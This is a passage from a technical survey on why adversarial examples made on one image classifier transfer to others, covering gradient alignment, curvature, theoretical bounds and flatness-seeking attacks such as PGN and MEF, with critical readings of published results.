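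Lengthening the perturbation doesn't always help, because the progress lost to curvature grows with the square of $L$. At $\beta/g=0.02$, the guarantee holds only for lengths between about 1.1 and 8.9. At $\beta/g=0.06$, it doesn't hold for any length, because the guaranteed progress peaks at 0.083. A target model can therefore mislabel an image and then return to the correct label farther along the same line, as ResNet-152 did in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

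Curvature can also help an example to transfer. Transfer is impossible if

$$L\cos\theta+\frac{\beta}{2g}L^2<r.$$

If the perturbation is exactly perpendicular to the target's gradient, curvature can contribute at most 0.04 units of progress at $\beta/g=0.02$, so the example can't transfer. At $\beta/g=0.06$, curvature can contribute up to 0.12 units, and the boundary might bend far enough to meet the example. Smoothness therefore doesn't always make a target easier to fool with transferred examples. It makes transfer depend more strictly on alignment, so well-aligned examples must transfer and badly aligned ones can't.

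A bent boundary can also make the displacement behave quite differently from noise. Suppose the target's boundary bends in only one sideways direction, and moving $b$ units in this direction reduces progress by $0.03\,b^2$ units. If the displacement from the example above lies entirely in this direction, it reduces progress by 0.119 units. That leaves 0.081 units, and the example doesn't transfer.

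Random noise of length 2 moves the image only about 0.036 units in the bent direction, because it spreads over all 3,072 dimensions. The bend therefore reduces the image's depth past the boundary by only about 0.00004 units, and an image at depth 0.1 keeps the wrong label about 99.7% of the time. Someone who tested only random noise would wrongly conclude that the displacement is harmless, when it prevents transfer. Whether this happens with real networks depends on whether their displacements line up with the few directions in which the boundary bends most.

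### Bounds on the probability of transfer

*TRS* (Yang et al., 2021) uses the same reasoning to prove lower and upper bounds on the probability of transfer. Its theorems assume that the limit $\beta$ holds for both models' loss gradients at every input and label. They use the lowest and highest values of gradient alignment over all inputs and labels, written here as $S_{\min}$ and $S_{\max}$.

The lower bound uses the fact that two arrows of length 1 with cosine $S$ have tips $\sqrt{2-2S}$ apart. If a perturbation of length $L$ moves the image a certain distance along the source's gradient, it must move it almost as far along the target's, with a shortfall of at most $L\sqrt{2-2S}$. If the attack always fools the source and both models label every ordinary image correctly, the bound for untargeted transfer simplifies to

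$$P[\text{transfer}]\ge\frac{c_S-c_T-L\sqrt{2-2S_{\min}}}{L-c_T}.$$

Here $c_S$ is a distance that every successful attack must cover along the source's gradient, and $c_T$ is a distance along the target's gradient that is enough to fool the target on any image. Both distances include an allowance for curvature, so a larger $\beta$ weakens the bound.

This lower bound is uninformative for ordinary networks. The distance $c_S$ can't exceed $L$, and $c_T$ is positive unless the target is more confident in every adversarial example's wrong label than in the original's correct label. When $c_T$ is positive, the bound can exceed zero only if $\sqrt{2-2S_{\min}}$ is less than 1, so even the lowest cosine must exceed 0.5. The average cosines that Liu and colleagues measured were at most a tenth of that.

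The flat condition can work with a cosine of 0.1 because it uses the perturbation's angle to the target's gradient, whereas Yang and colleagues' bound uses only the fact that the perturbation fooled the source. If the perturbation lies exactly along the source's gradient, the image moves $0.1L$ along the target's gradient when the cosine is 0.1. The inequality in their proof guarantees only that the image moves no more than $0.34L$ against the target's gradient.

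The upper bound is

$$P[\text{transfer}]\le\frac{\xi_S+\xi_T}{\ell_{\min}-LB\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{1+S_{\max}}{2}}\right)-\beta L^2},$$

as long as the denominator is positive. The $\xi$ terms are the two models' average losses on ordinary images, $B$ is a limit on the length of their gradients, and $\ell_{\min}$ is the smallest loss that either model has for any wrong label on an ordinary image.

The square root appears because no perturbation can follow two different gradients perfectly. The best compromise points midway between them. If the gradients are perpendicular, it still achieves 71% of the full progress along each, so the factor in brackets falls only from 2 for parallel gradients to 1.71 for perpendicular ones.

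For example, suppose $L=B=1$, $\ell_{\min}=5$ and the two average losses add up to 0.2. At $\beta=1$, the upper bound is 10% for parallel gradients and 8.7% for perpendicular ones. At $\beta=3$, the bound for perpendicular gradients is 68%. Here, smoothness limits transfer much more than perpendicular gradients do. But the bound must also hold for a perturbation aimed midway between the gradients, and an attacker who sees only the source model can't aim there.

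Real networks rarely meet the conditions for the upper bound either. If one of the models confidently mislabels even a single ordinary image, $\ell_{\min}$ is close to zero and the theorem gives no useful bound. ReLU networks also violate the smoothness condition for every finite $\beta$, because their gradients jump at the kinks. The theorems show how alignment and smoothness interact, but they can't predict the transfer rate between two ordinary ImageNet classifiers.

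Yang and colleagues also prove a bound that doesn't involve gradients. Suppose each model mislabels at most a fraction $e$ of ordinary images, and the probability of any event differs by at most $\rho$ between ordinary images and attacked ones. Then the two models can disagree on at most a fraction $2e+\rho$ of the attacked images. If $\rho$ is small, an attack that fools one model must usually fool the other.

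But a successful attack makes $\rho$ close to 1, because the source mislabels ordinary images with probability at most $e$ and attacked images with probability close to 1. As long as the perturbation doesn't change the correct label, the resulting guarantee is never above zero.

### Training networks to transfer less

Yang and colleagues tested their ideas by training ensembles, which combine the outputs of several networks. They trained one ensemble with a penalty only on the alignment of its members' gradients, and a second with an added penalty on the length of the gradients at the training images. In the full method, the length penalty applied instead to the longest gradients that a search could find near each training image. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 against an attacker with full access to the ensemble, with the largest permitted change to a pixel value in brackets.

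| Penalty during training | One step (0.02) | 50 steps (0.01) | 50 steps (0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient alignment only | 56.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Alignment, and gradient length at the training image | 35.8% | 15.7% | 0.5% |
| Alignment, and longest gradient nearby | 44.2% | 50.5% | 15.1% |

The penalty on alignment alone gave the best protection of the three against a single-step attack, but it gave none against a 50-step attack, even when the permitted change was half as large. This would be expected if the gradients were perpendicular at the image but changed quickly around it, because an attack with many steps can follow those changes.

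These accuracies don't measure transfer directly. The method also penalises the length of the gradients rather than how fast they change, on the grounds that networks with shorter gradients tend to be smoother. Shorter gradients can also move the boundary farther from the image, which would make each member harder to fool even if transfer between the members stayed the same.

Yang and colleagues measured transfer between ensemble members separately. It was low for their full method and for DVERGE, an earlier method that trains the members to have different weaknesses. It remained high for GAL, another earlier method, which penalises gradient alignment but doesn't enforce smoothness. Perpendicular gradients alone were evidently not enough to prevent transfer. The full method also did best against examples made on models outside the ensemble. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 0.06, its ensemble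 stayed above 25% accuracy, while all the earlier methods fell below 6%.

### Theories of why a shared direction exists

The transfer condition doesn't explain why a perturbation made on one model should have a positive cosine with another model's gradient. For linear models, there is a simple partial explanation. Suppose two linear classifiers both label image $a$ "cat" and image $b$ "dog". Both must change their label somewhere on the line from $a$ to $b$. Because the models are linear, moving any other cat image far enough in the same direction will also change its label on both.

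Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018) proved in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* that some directions produce adversarial perturbations for many classifiers and many inputs at once. Such directions always exist for linear classifiers that separate the same set of points, and they exist with high probability for linear classifiers trained on independent samples from the same data source. They extended the result to large classes of two-layer ReLU networks. They also found that adversarial directions for these networks transfer to linear classifiers, but not necessarily the reverse. So even when two models share an adversarial direction, an attack on either one may not find it.

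Chen and Liu (2023), in *A Theory of Transfer-Based Black-Box Attacks*, explain transfer without using gradient alignment. They assume that natural images lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the pixel space, and that images of different classes are at least $2\lambda$ apart. With two classes, a classifier in their theory multiplies two factors, and the sign of the product determines the label. One factor depends on which class's region is nearer. The other is

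$$\phi(x)=\frac{\rho-D(x)}{\rho+D(x)},$$

where $D(x)$ is the distance from $x$ to the surface of natural images and $\rho$ is now a fixed distance. This factor is positive near the surface and becomes negative more than $\rho$ away from it.

A perturbation no longer than $\lambda$ is too short to change which class is nearer, so if it fools the source, it must have moved the image more than $\rho$ from the surface and made $\phi$ negative. The target has the same factor $\phi$, so its label changes too, and every such adversarial example transfers. The source doesn't need to label the original image correctly, as long as the image belongs to one of the regions the source has learned. Chen and Liu use this to explain why Papernot and colleagues could attack a target successfully with an inaccurate source model.

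However, the theorem nearly assumes its conclusion, because both models have the same $\phi$. If the target's $\rho$ were larger than the source's, an example just beyond the source's limit would fail on the target. Chen and Liu also consider classifiers whose second factor depends on the regions each model has learned for itself. With these classifiers, none of the source's adversarial examples transfer for images well inside the regions that both models cover.

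The classifiers for which every adversarial example transfers also conflict with premise 1. If the surface has few dimensions and isn't tightly folded, random noise points almost entirely away from it, so noise only slightly longer than $\rho$ would change the label nearly every time. In the experiments by Sutton and colleagues, even noise up to twice as long as the adversarial perturbation almost never changed the label. Chen and Liu's wider family of classifiers can closely imitate the adversarial examples of any perfectly accurate classifier, but their theorem about complete transfer doesn't cover that whole family.

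The theory also gives a possible reason why transferred attacks often fail. An image has to get more than $\rho$ away from the surface of natural images before its label changes. If the surface folds back close to itself, a step away from one fold can bring the image nearer to the next. Chen and Liu prove that every image has an adversarial example if $\rho$ is smaller than a certain width, the distance an image can move straight out from any point on the surface before another part of the surface might be nearer. The "curvature" in this result describes that surface and doesn't measure how strongly a decision boundary bends.

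For ReLU networks that approximate these classifiers, they could prove only that an adversarial example reduces the target's confidence, not that it changes the label. In a very small experiment, they trained a two-layer network on points from a plane in three-dimensional space, and its score fell as the input moved away from the plane. The result agrees with one assumption of the theory, but the experiment doesn't test transfer between image classifiers.

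### Separating the shared part by retraining

In *Adversarial Example Decomposition*, He, Lou and colleagues (2018) split a perturbation into a part shared between models and a part specific to one. They trained ten copies of ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights and made an ordinary perturbation on one copy, the source. They then attacked the other nine copies together, assuming that the copies' peculiarities would largely cancel out and leave a direction that all the copies share. Finally, they removed the part of the source's perturbation that lay along this shared direction, which left the part specific to the source's starting weights.

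They tested all three perturbations on the source and on five more copies not used to make them. They repeated the experiment with DenseNet121, another convolutional network. The attacks took ten steps and could change each pixel value by up to about 4 of 255 levels. The table shows the share of images on which each perturbation fooled the network.

| Perturbation | ResNet18: source | ResNet18: unseen copies | DenseNet121: source | DenseNet121: unseen copies |
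|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | 68.3% | 46.7% | 70.0% | 49.8% |
| Shared part | 63.7% | 59.5% | 64.3% | 66.6% |
| Initialization-specific part | 60.2% | 20.3% | 64.9% | 29.6% |

The shared part in the table is the attack on the nine copies at full strength. The source's own perturbation contained much less of it. With pixel values from −1 to 1, the component along the shared direction had length 0.386 and the remainder 1.319, so the shared component made up about 8% of the squared length. Removing it shortened the perturbation by about 4% but cut the success rate on unseen ResNet18 copies from 46.7% to 20.3%. On the source, the rate fell only from 68.3% to 60.2%. As in the calculation with a flat boundary, a small part of the perturbation accounted for much of the transfer.

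The remainder does not act like random noise on the source model, because it fools that model 60.2% of the time on its own. For comparison, the ResNet tested by Song and colleagues lost less than 5 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 under random noise with a limit about twice as large. A displacement that fools one network can have almost no effect on another.

Even on the unseen copies, the remainder had more effect than expected from noise. One likely reason is that nine copies aren't enough to identify the shared direction exactly. Suppose each copy's perturbation consists of a shared part and a private part, the private parts are perpendicular and equally long, and attacking nine copies together gives the average of their perturbations. The lengths reported by He and colleagues would then imply a cosine of about 0.135 between the perturbations of any two copies, over seven times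 the typical size for random directions. The projection would have removed only about 58% of the source's shared part.

Their other results fit this explanation. When they used fewer copies to find the shared direction, the remainder transferred better. In their smallest setting, with three models, it fooled unseen copies 29.2% of the time. When they subtracted one and a half times the shared piece, the success rate on the nine copies fell from 16.6% to 9.4%, but the rate on the source also fell, from 52.7% to 42.9%. The 52.7% should match the 60.2% in the table, but the two differ, so differences of a few points between these experiments may mean little.

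Longer perturbations transferred better, as the condition $L\cos\theta>r$ predicts. When the limit on the change to each pixel value was a third of the original, the whole perturbation fooled the source 39.0% of the time and unseen copies 14.4% of the time. When the limit was twice the original, the rates were 81.2% and 73.6%. A perturbation made on the source must be longer to cross other networks' boundaries than to cross the source's, because $\cos\theta$ is smaller for those networks.

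Part of the displacement also depends on the network's architecture. He et al. attacked several copies of one architecture together and then removed the part that also worked on three other architectures. For GoogLeNet, the remainder fooled new copies of GoogLeNet 44.8% of the time and new copies of the other architectures 26.2% of the time. For ResNet18, the difference was smaller, with rates of 36.9% and 30.3%. Random noise should not affect networks with the source's architecture more than others.

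All the networks in these experiments had only ten passes through the training data, so the split might look different after full training.

The ordinary attack also put more of its length than necessary into the initialization-specific part. He and colleagues combined the two parts in different proportions and then moved every pixel value to the permitted limit. With 1.5 times as much weight on the shared direction as on the specific one, the perturbation fooled the source model 69.4% of the time, compared with 69.8% for the original perturbation when its pixel values were also moved to the limit. On copies not used to make the perturbation, the rate rose from 51.0% to 62.8%.

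## Whether examples chosen to withstand noise transfer better

He and colleagues made perturbations that transferred better, but they needed several trained copies of a network. An attacker with only one source model can look for an adversarial example surrounded by inputs that also fool that model. If examples transfer because an attack on the source amounts to a noisy copy of an attack on the target, these examples should transfer more often than ordinary ones.

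In a simple case, the target is a copy of the source shifted by a small vector $s$. The attacker doesn't know $s$, but if the source's loss is high everywhere near an adversarial example $x'$, the target's loss at $x'$ must be high as well.

For example, suppose an attack can end at one of two maxima of the source model's loss, a sharp peak or a plateau. At a distance $t$ from the maximum, the loss is $10-20t$ on the peak and $6-t$ on the plateau, and the model mislabels the input whenever the loss is above 1. An ordinary attack would end at the peak, where the loss is higher. But that example stays mislabeled only under shifts smaller than 0.45, while the one on the plateau stays mislabeled under shifts of up to 5.

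Wu, Luo and Wunsch (2023) argue in *GNP Attack* that a minor shift of the decision boundary will not change the loss much in a flat region, and they cite earlier findings that different networks often have similar boundaries. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2023) reason by analogy with training in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima*. Networks whose weights lie in a flat minimum of the training loss often do better on new images, so adversarial examples at a flat maximum might fool new models more often. The analogy is a reason to try flat maxima, but it doesn't explain why they would help examples transfer.

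### Three measures of flatness

Flatness is how little the source's loss varies in a small neighbourhood of an adversarial example. Let $B$ be the set of inputs in which every pixel value is within $\xi$ of its value in $x'$, and let $\ell$ be the source's loss for the correct label. Ge and colleagues use the largest gradient nearby,

$$\max_{z\in B}\|\nabla\ell(z)\|,$$

which is small in a flat region. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness*, favour the spread of the loss, which is the average of $|\ell(z)-\ell(x')|$ over random points $z$ in $B$. A 2022 method called RAP (reverse adversarial perturbation) uses the worst loss, meaning the worst for the attacker:

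$$\min_{z\in B}\ell(z).$$

These measures can disagree even for a linear classifier. Suppose there are two classes and the adversarial example lies at depth $m$ beyond a flat boundary, where the logistic loss is $\log(1+e^{m})$. The gradient has length 0.5 at the boundary and 0.95 at $m=3$, so the deeper example is less flat by the first measure. It also has a larger spread of loss for small $\xi$. Only the worst loss, which is higher for the deeper example, favours it, although random noise is less likely to undo its wrong label.

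Flatness helps an attack only if the loss is also high. An ordinary image that the source model classifies correctly with great confidence lies in a very flat region, because its loss and gradient are both near zero. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) likewise argues that an attack that accepts a lower loss to gain flatness may be too weak to fool the target.

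The size of the neighbourhood matters too. In the tests by Ge and colleagues, the attacks could change each pixel value by up to 16 of 255 levels, and RAP searched for the worst loss within 16 levels of the adversarial example. That neighbourhood always contains the original image, so if the source classifies the original correctly, no adversarial example can have a neighbourhood of this size in which every point fools the source. But a random point in the neighbourhood is very unlikely to lie near the original, so the average loss can be high even though the worst loss is low.

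### How attacks search for flat regions

An attack with a gradient penalty maximises the loss minus a multiple of the gradient's length. To do this exactly, it needs to know how the gradient changes in response to every pixel value. For an image of 299 by 299 pixels, the full table of these second derivatives has about 72 billion entries. Wu and colleagues avoid the table by computing the gradient twice, at the current point ($g_1$) and 0.01 units further along it ($g_2$). The attack then moves each pixel value according to the sign of

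$$1.8\,g_1-0.8\,g_2.$$

If the two gradients are equal, this is $g_1$. If the loss gets steeper further on in some direction, the subtraction turns the attack away from that direction.

The neighbourhood's size, 0.01, is not much smaller than the distance that random noise would move an image along the gradient. Changing every pixel value by 8 levels in an image of 150,528 dimensions produces a perturbation about 12 units long, but random noise of that length moves the image only about 0.03 units in any fixed direction. A displacement that isn't random could move it much further.

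Ge and colleagues also compare two gradients, but they compute the first at a random point near the adversarial example and the second slightly downhill from it. Their full method, PGN (penalising gradient norm), averages the results over 20 random points at every step. Lowering the spread of the loss while keeping the loss high leads to a similar procedure, which raises the average loss of many random neighbours. At each step, RAP instead searches for the small change to the adversarial example that lowers the loss most, then adjusts the example to raise the loss at the resulting point.

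### What happens to transfer

Wu and colleagues tested the gradient penalty on 5,000 ImageNet images that all eleven of their networks classified correctly. They made adversarial examples on ResNet50 and tried them on the other ten networks, all convolutional. With changes of up to 8 levels, the penalty raised the average success rate of a plain iterative attack from 27% to 54%. It raised the rate from 39% to 52% for an attack with momentum, which carries earlier gradients over into each new step, and from 61% to 72% for an attack that randomly resizes and pads the image. With changes of up to 4 levels, the plain attack's success rate rose from 12% to 22%.

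Ge and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet-type images, with Inception-v3 as the source model. In the test that best isolates the penalty's effect, they added the penalty to a plain iterative attack and calculated the second derivatives directly. Every attack in this test fooled the source model on every image.

| Attack on Inception-v3 | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-152 | Time for 1,000 images |
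|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 27.8% | 19.1% | 38.1% | 35.2% | 52 s |
| Penalty, direct calculation | 39.2% | 30.2% | 47.0% | 45.5% | 470 s |
| Penalty, two gradients | 37.9% | 28.6% | 45.7% | 44.6% | 96 s |

The penalty alone improved transfer by about 9 to 11 percentage points, and the approximation that takes less computation kept most of this gain. PGN did far better, succeeding 90.6% of the time on Inception-v4, compared with 51.0% for an ordinary momentum attack and 84.5% for RAP. Against a network trained on adversarial examples from several models, PGN succeeded 45.3% of the time and the momentum attack 10.9%. These comparisons start from a different baseline, but PGN's gains over the momentum attack are so much larger than the penalty's effect that something else must contribute.

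Averaging over random points is the most likely reason that PGN's examples transfer better. Qiu and colleagues compared many attacks on four source networks and seven targets per source, with pixel changes of up to 16 levels. An ordinary momentum attack succeeded 57.9% of the time on average across the 28 pairs. FEM, which raises the average loss of random neighbours but has no gradient penalty, succeeded 86.2% of the time, and PGN, which includes the penalty, succeeded 88.2% of the time. Most of the improvement therefore did not require the penalty. The penalty may still add something, because Ge and colleagues found that transfer improved as they gave the downhill gradient more weight, up to half of the total.

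Qiu and colleagues' attack, MEF (maximin expected flatness), combines the average and the worst case. It searches within 32 levels of the adversarial example for small neighbourhoods where the average loss is low, then raises the loss there. With the same amount of computation as PGN, it succeeded 94.8% of the time across the 28 pairs. MEF also improves transfer to vision transformers, though success rates there are lower. From ResNet-50 to the transformer ViT-B/16, the momentum attack succeeded 20.2% of the time, PGN 51.4% and MEF 56.0%.

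The figures for RAP are less reliable. For the same source and adversarially trained target, Ge and colleagues report a success rate of 56.9%, while Qiu and colleagues report 16.3%. Their figures for the ordinary momentum attack differ by only 0.2 percentage points, so differences in the images or networks probably do not explain the gap. The two groups ran RAP with slightly different step sizes, but that difference seems too small to account for it.

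### Whether flatter examples are the ones that transfer

Higher success rates don't show that flatness is why these attacks work. A more direct test compares how flat each attack's examples are with how often they transfer. Qiu and colleagues report both for eleven attacks on ResNet-50, and the table gives seven of these attacks. They measured flatness at random points within 32 levels of each adversarial example. The transfer rates are averages over the seven targets.

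| Attack | What it does to find flat regions | Spread of loss | Average change in gradient | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNP | Penalises the gradient | 50.5 | 0.53 | 77.1% |
| RAP | Raises the worst loss nearby | 16.0 | 0.45 | 77.3% |
| FEM | Raises the average loss nearby | 12.2 | 0.55 | 91.2% |
| PGN | Penalises gradients at random neighbours | 2.9 | 0.37 | 89.8% |
| TPA | Penalises the average gradient nearby | 2.7 | 0.18 | 69.9% |
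| APP | Raises the average loss nearby | 2.4 | 0.47 | 87.4% |
| MEF (20 steps) | Raises the average loss in the weakest neighbourhoods | 2.3 | 0.10 | 96.3% |

MEF fits the theory, with the highest transfer rate and nearly the lowest spread. TPA contradicts it, because its examples are flatter than PGN's by both measures, yet it has the lowest transfer rate of all eleven attacks. FEM's examples have about four times the spread of PGN's and the largest change in gradient of any attack, but they transfer slightly better than PGN's. The results with ResNet-101 as the source model show the same reversals.

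Over all eleven attacks on ResNet-50, the correlation with transfer is about −0.47 for the spread of the loss and −0.21 for the change in gradient. Without TPA, the correlation for the spread is −0.80, so the conclusion depends heavily on a single attack. Each attack is only one data point, however many images went into it. The attacks also aren't independent, because researchers designed the newer ones to improve on the older ones. If newer attacks produce flatter examples that also transfer better, flatness and transfer will correlate even if neither causes the other.

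GNP penalises the gradient, but its examples surprisingly have the largest spread of all. This is probably because the penalty acts on a tiny neighbourhood and the researchers measured a much larger one.

Qiu and colleagues give a possible explanation for TPA. When they ran four of the attacks for 100 steps, TPA's gradient hardly changed direction between steps, with an average cosine of 0.88, compared with 0.10 for RAP. They infer that attacks like TPA settle too early on a poor plateau, while attacks like RAP keep jumping between sharp features. If TPA's plateau is low, its examples may be flat and still lie too close to the boundary. The spread measures how much the loss varies but not how high it is, so it wouldn't be enough to detect this.

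Adversarial examples in flat regions do not always withstand denoising better than ordinary ones. The defence HGD uses a trained denoiser to remove the perturbation before the network classifies the image. With examples made on ResNet-50, the ordinary momentum attack, which does not seek flat regions, succeeded against HGD 19.4% of the time. Among attacks that do seek them, FEM succeeded 72.2% of the time and PGN 62.5%, but TPA succeeded only 6.7% of the time and RAP 4.0%. A denoiser's change is far from random, so the network can classify an example correctly after denoising even if the example's surroundings are flat on average.

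### Neighbourhoods that only look flat

Critics of flatness mostly accept that it helps but argue that attacks measure it badly. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes regions where the loss is flat close to the adversarial example but changes sharply a little further away. An attack that uses only nearby gradients can end up in such a region. Suppose the source model's loss is 6 everywhere within 0.1 units of the example and falls to 0 just beyond that distance. A search with a radius of 0.05 would find the loss completely flat, but a shift of 0.2 would make the example fail.

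One proposal is to add the largest drop in the loss nearby to the radius times the largest gradient nearby. The second term should already reveal any cliff within the radius. The loss can't fall by more than the distance travelled times the steepest slope on the way, so a large drop within a ball of Euclidean radius $\xi$ requires a large gradient somewhere in that ball. But real attacks don't find the largest gradient. PGN tries 20 random points per step, which can easily miss a narrow cliff in hundreds of thousands of dimensions. Deceptive flatness therefore comes more from the radius and the sampling than from how flatness is defined.

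Zhang and colleagues report that their attack transfers better than six earlier ones. They changed both the definition of flatness and how the attack samples nearby points, so this result alone doesn't show that avoiding deceptive flatness caused the improvement.

There is a deeper disagreement about what anyone has proved. Qiu and colleagues take issue with *Transferability Bound Theory*, a 2024 paper by Fan and colleagues that introduced TPA. By their account, it concluded that flatness has very little effect on transfer, and it did so because it ignored higher derivatives of the loss. They offer a bound of their own on the difference between the two models' losses:

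$$\big|\ell_T(x+\delta)-\ell_S(x+\delta)\big|\le\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\frac{\|\delta\|^n}{n!}\,\big(R_n^S+C_n+R_n^T\big).$$

Here $R_n^S$ and $R_n^T$ are the average changes in the $n$-th derivative of the source's and target's losses within a neighbourhood of $x$, and $C_n$ is the average difference between the two models' $n$-th derivatives there. The zeroth derivative is the loss itself. Qiu and colleagues conclude that flattening the source's loss is necessary and sufficient for better transfer in practice.

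The bound doesn't support this conclusion. In the theorem, $x$ is the original image, so $R_n^S$ measures flatness around an image that the attacker can't choose. One can apply the same inequality at the adversarial example $x'$ instead, with no further perturbation. All the terms except the first then vanish, which leaves

$$|\ell_T(x')-\ell_S(x')|\le R_0^S+C_0+R_0^T.$$

Now the attacker can reduce $R_0^S$, but $C_0$ may still be large. Suppose the source's loss is 10 throughout the neighbourhood and the target's loss is 0. Both losses are flat, but $C_0$ is 10 and the example doesn't transfer. Flatness in both models is therefore not sufficient for transfer. To prove a theorem about transfer, we need some reason to expect the two models to be similar near $x'$, and $C_0$ only denotes their difference.

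Qiu and colleagues also argue that the terms with $n>1$ hardly matter because $\|\delta\|$ is much less than 1. This is hard to reconcile with their criticism of Fan and colleagues for leaving out higher derivatives. Also, $\|\delta\|$ is much less than 1 only in the maximum norm, while their measures of flatness use the Euclidean norm. A change of 16 levels in every pixel value of their images has a Euclidean length of about 32, so the factors $\|\delta\|^n/n!$ keep growing until $n$ is about 32, where they reach roughly $10^{13}$. The higher terms are small only if the derivatives shrink faster than these factors grow. The expansion behind the bound isn't generally valid for ReLU networks, because their gradients jump at the kinks.

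A flat region that two source models share is evidently better for the attacker than one found on a single model, as one would expect if $C_0$ matters. When Qiu and colleagues ran PGN on ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 together, the resulting examples fooled ViT-B/16 68.7% of the time, compared with 51.4% and 50.1% for each source alone.

### Flatness, depth or direction

Attacks that search for flat regions also change at least two other things that affect transfer. One is depth, meaning how far the example is past the decision boundary. If the boundary is flat, the lowest loss within a Euclidean ball of radius $\xi$ around an example at depth $m$ is the loss at depth $m-\xi$, so raising that lowest loss means pushing the example deeper. The examples might then transfer because of their depth alone.

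Averaging the gradients at many random neighbours can also improve the direction of the perturbation, because the attack then follows the gradient of the average loss, in which rapid variations that belong only to the source cancel out. In the earlier example of a rippling boundary, if the source is the network with the ripple and the target is the one with the straight boundary, their gradients at the origin are almost perpendicular. Averaged over a full ripple, however, the source's gradient points the same way as the target's, so the attack moves straight toward the target's boundary. The attack transfers better because of this improved direction, and not because the example it produces is flatter, since the source's score ripples just as steeply there.

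A similar explanation could account for why the gradient penalty helps even without averaging. The penalty turns the attack away from directions in which the loss gets steeper. If these directions depend more on the source model's peculiarities than on what it shares with other models, the remaining perturbation will align better with the target's gradient. Ge and colleagues gained 9 to 11 percentage points from the penalty alone, which is compatible with both this explanation and the one based on flatness.

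An experiment could separate these causes by making many adversarial examples from the same image on the same source model, with equal perturbation lengths and equal depth beyond the model's boundary but different flatness. If the flatter examples still transferred more often, depth couldn't be the reason. This would work better than comparing whole attacks, which differ in too many respects. The examples should start from the same image because Katzir and Elovici found that transfer depends strongly on the starting image.

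Researchers could test whether direction explains the effect of flatness by measuring the cosine between each perturbation and the target's gradient at the original image. If flatness no longer predicted transfer among examples with equal cosines, its apparent effect would come from better alignment. Researchers could also split each flat or sharp example into shared and initialization-specific parts, as He and colleagues did, and check whether searching for flatness mainly increases the shared part.

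The most direct test of premise 3 would replace random noise with the differences between perturbations found on different models. Researchers could attack several other models from the same image, subtract each resulting perturbation from the source model's, and measure how often the adversarial example keeps its wrong label on the source model when shifted by these differences. If this rate predicted transfer to new models better than survival under random noise of the same length did, transfer would depend on the direction of the shift as well as its size.

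## Whether smoother source models produce examples that transfer better

Searching for a flat region changes which adversarial example the attacker finds, but not the source model. An attacker can also train a smoother source, or keep the same source and follow a smoothed version of its gradient. If the targets stay fixed, any change in transfer must come from the perturbation the source produces.

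### Averaging away local detail

The gradient of a ReLU network jumps where a unit switches on or off, and these jumps occur in different places in networks trained from different random initializations. The gradient at an image therefore mixes the broad trend of the loss with detail that holds only very close to that image, and both affect the direction of a gradient-based attack.

Averaging over noisy copies of the image separates the two. Let $\ell$ be the source's loss and $\xi$ be Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 in each pixel value. The noise-averaged loss and its gradient are

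$$\ell_\sigma(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(x+\sigma\xi)\big],\qquad \nabla\ell_\sigma(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\ell(x+\sigma\xi)\big].$$

In practice, the attacker draws $m$ noisy copies, computes the gradient at each and takes the mean.

How much detail this removes depends on the amount of noise. In the earlier example of a rippling boundary, the score was $a-1+0.1\sin(1000\,b)$ and the gradient at the origin was $(1,100)$. Averaging over noise multiplies a wave $\sin(\omega b)$ by $e^{-\omega^2\sigma^2/2}$. With $\sigma=0.005$, the ripple shrinks by a factor of about 270,000, and the gradient becomes roughly $(1,\,0.0004)$. A slow wave with $\omega=10$ would lose only about 0.1% of its height with the same noise. With $\sigma=0.001$, however, 61% of the ripple would remain.

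Averaging also limits how fast the gradient can change. If the gradient of $\ell$ is never longer than $B$, the gradient of $\ell_\sigma$ changes by at most about $0.8B/\sigma$ per unit of distance, even if $\ell$ has kinks. This is because the noise distributions around nearby points overlap, which is also why randomized smoothing works.

Training a network on noisy images has a weaker effect. It lowers $\ell_\sigma$ at the training images, and for small noise

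$$\ell_\sigma(x)\approx\ell(x)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_i\frac{\partial^2\ell}{\partial x_i^2}(x),$$

so training penalises a loss that bends upwards around the images. But the attacker of such a network still faces $\ell$, not $\ell_\sigma$, and bends of opposite sign can cancel in the sum.

None of this guarantees better transfer. Averaging helps only if the detail it removes belongs to the source alone more than the remaining trend does. Suppose that the fully averaged gradient has cosine $c$ with the target's gradient. Suppose also that each noisy copy adds independent detail, perpendicular to both, with $q$ times the squared length of the averaged gradient. With $m$ copies, the cosine is then

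$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+q/m}}.$$

For $c=0.2$ and $q=9$, it rises from 0.063 with one copy to 0.166 with 20 and 0.192 with 100.

Wu, Zhu and colleagues tested whether real networks behave this way in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018), which Wu and Zhu revised as *Towards Understanding and Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2020). They averaged the source's gradient over copies of the input with added noise (standard deviation 15 out of 255 levels) and compared the result with the target's ordinary gradient. They did this for a pair of VGG networks and for a DenseNet source with a VGG target. In both cases, the cosine similarity between the two gradients rose steadily as they averaged over more copies.

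They then split a ResNet-34's gradient into two parts, one along its averaged gradient and one perpendicular to it. For the photograph they plotted, a small step in either direction changed the ResNet's label. A small step along the averaged gradient also changed a DenseNet-121's label, but the DenseNet kept the correct label even after a large step in the perpendicular direction. The perpendicular part was therefore a weakness of the ResNet that the DenseNet did not share, much like the initialization-specific part that He and colleagues isolated by retraining.

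### What averaging does to transfer

Wu and Zhu compared two iterative attacks on 5,000 ImageNet photographs that all the networks classified correctly. Both attacks could change each pixel value by at most 15 levels and computed 100 gradients per image. The plain attack took 100 steps, using one gradient at each, while the averaged attack took five steps and averaged the gradients of 20 noisy copies at each. Across all 20 source-target pairs of five convolutional networks, the average success rate was 47% for the plain attack and 72% for the averaged attack. The table gives the results for six of the pairs.

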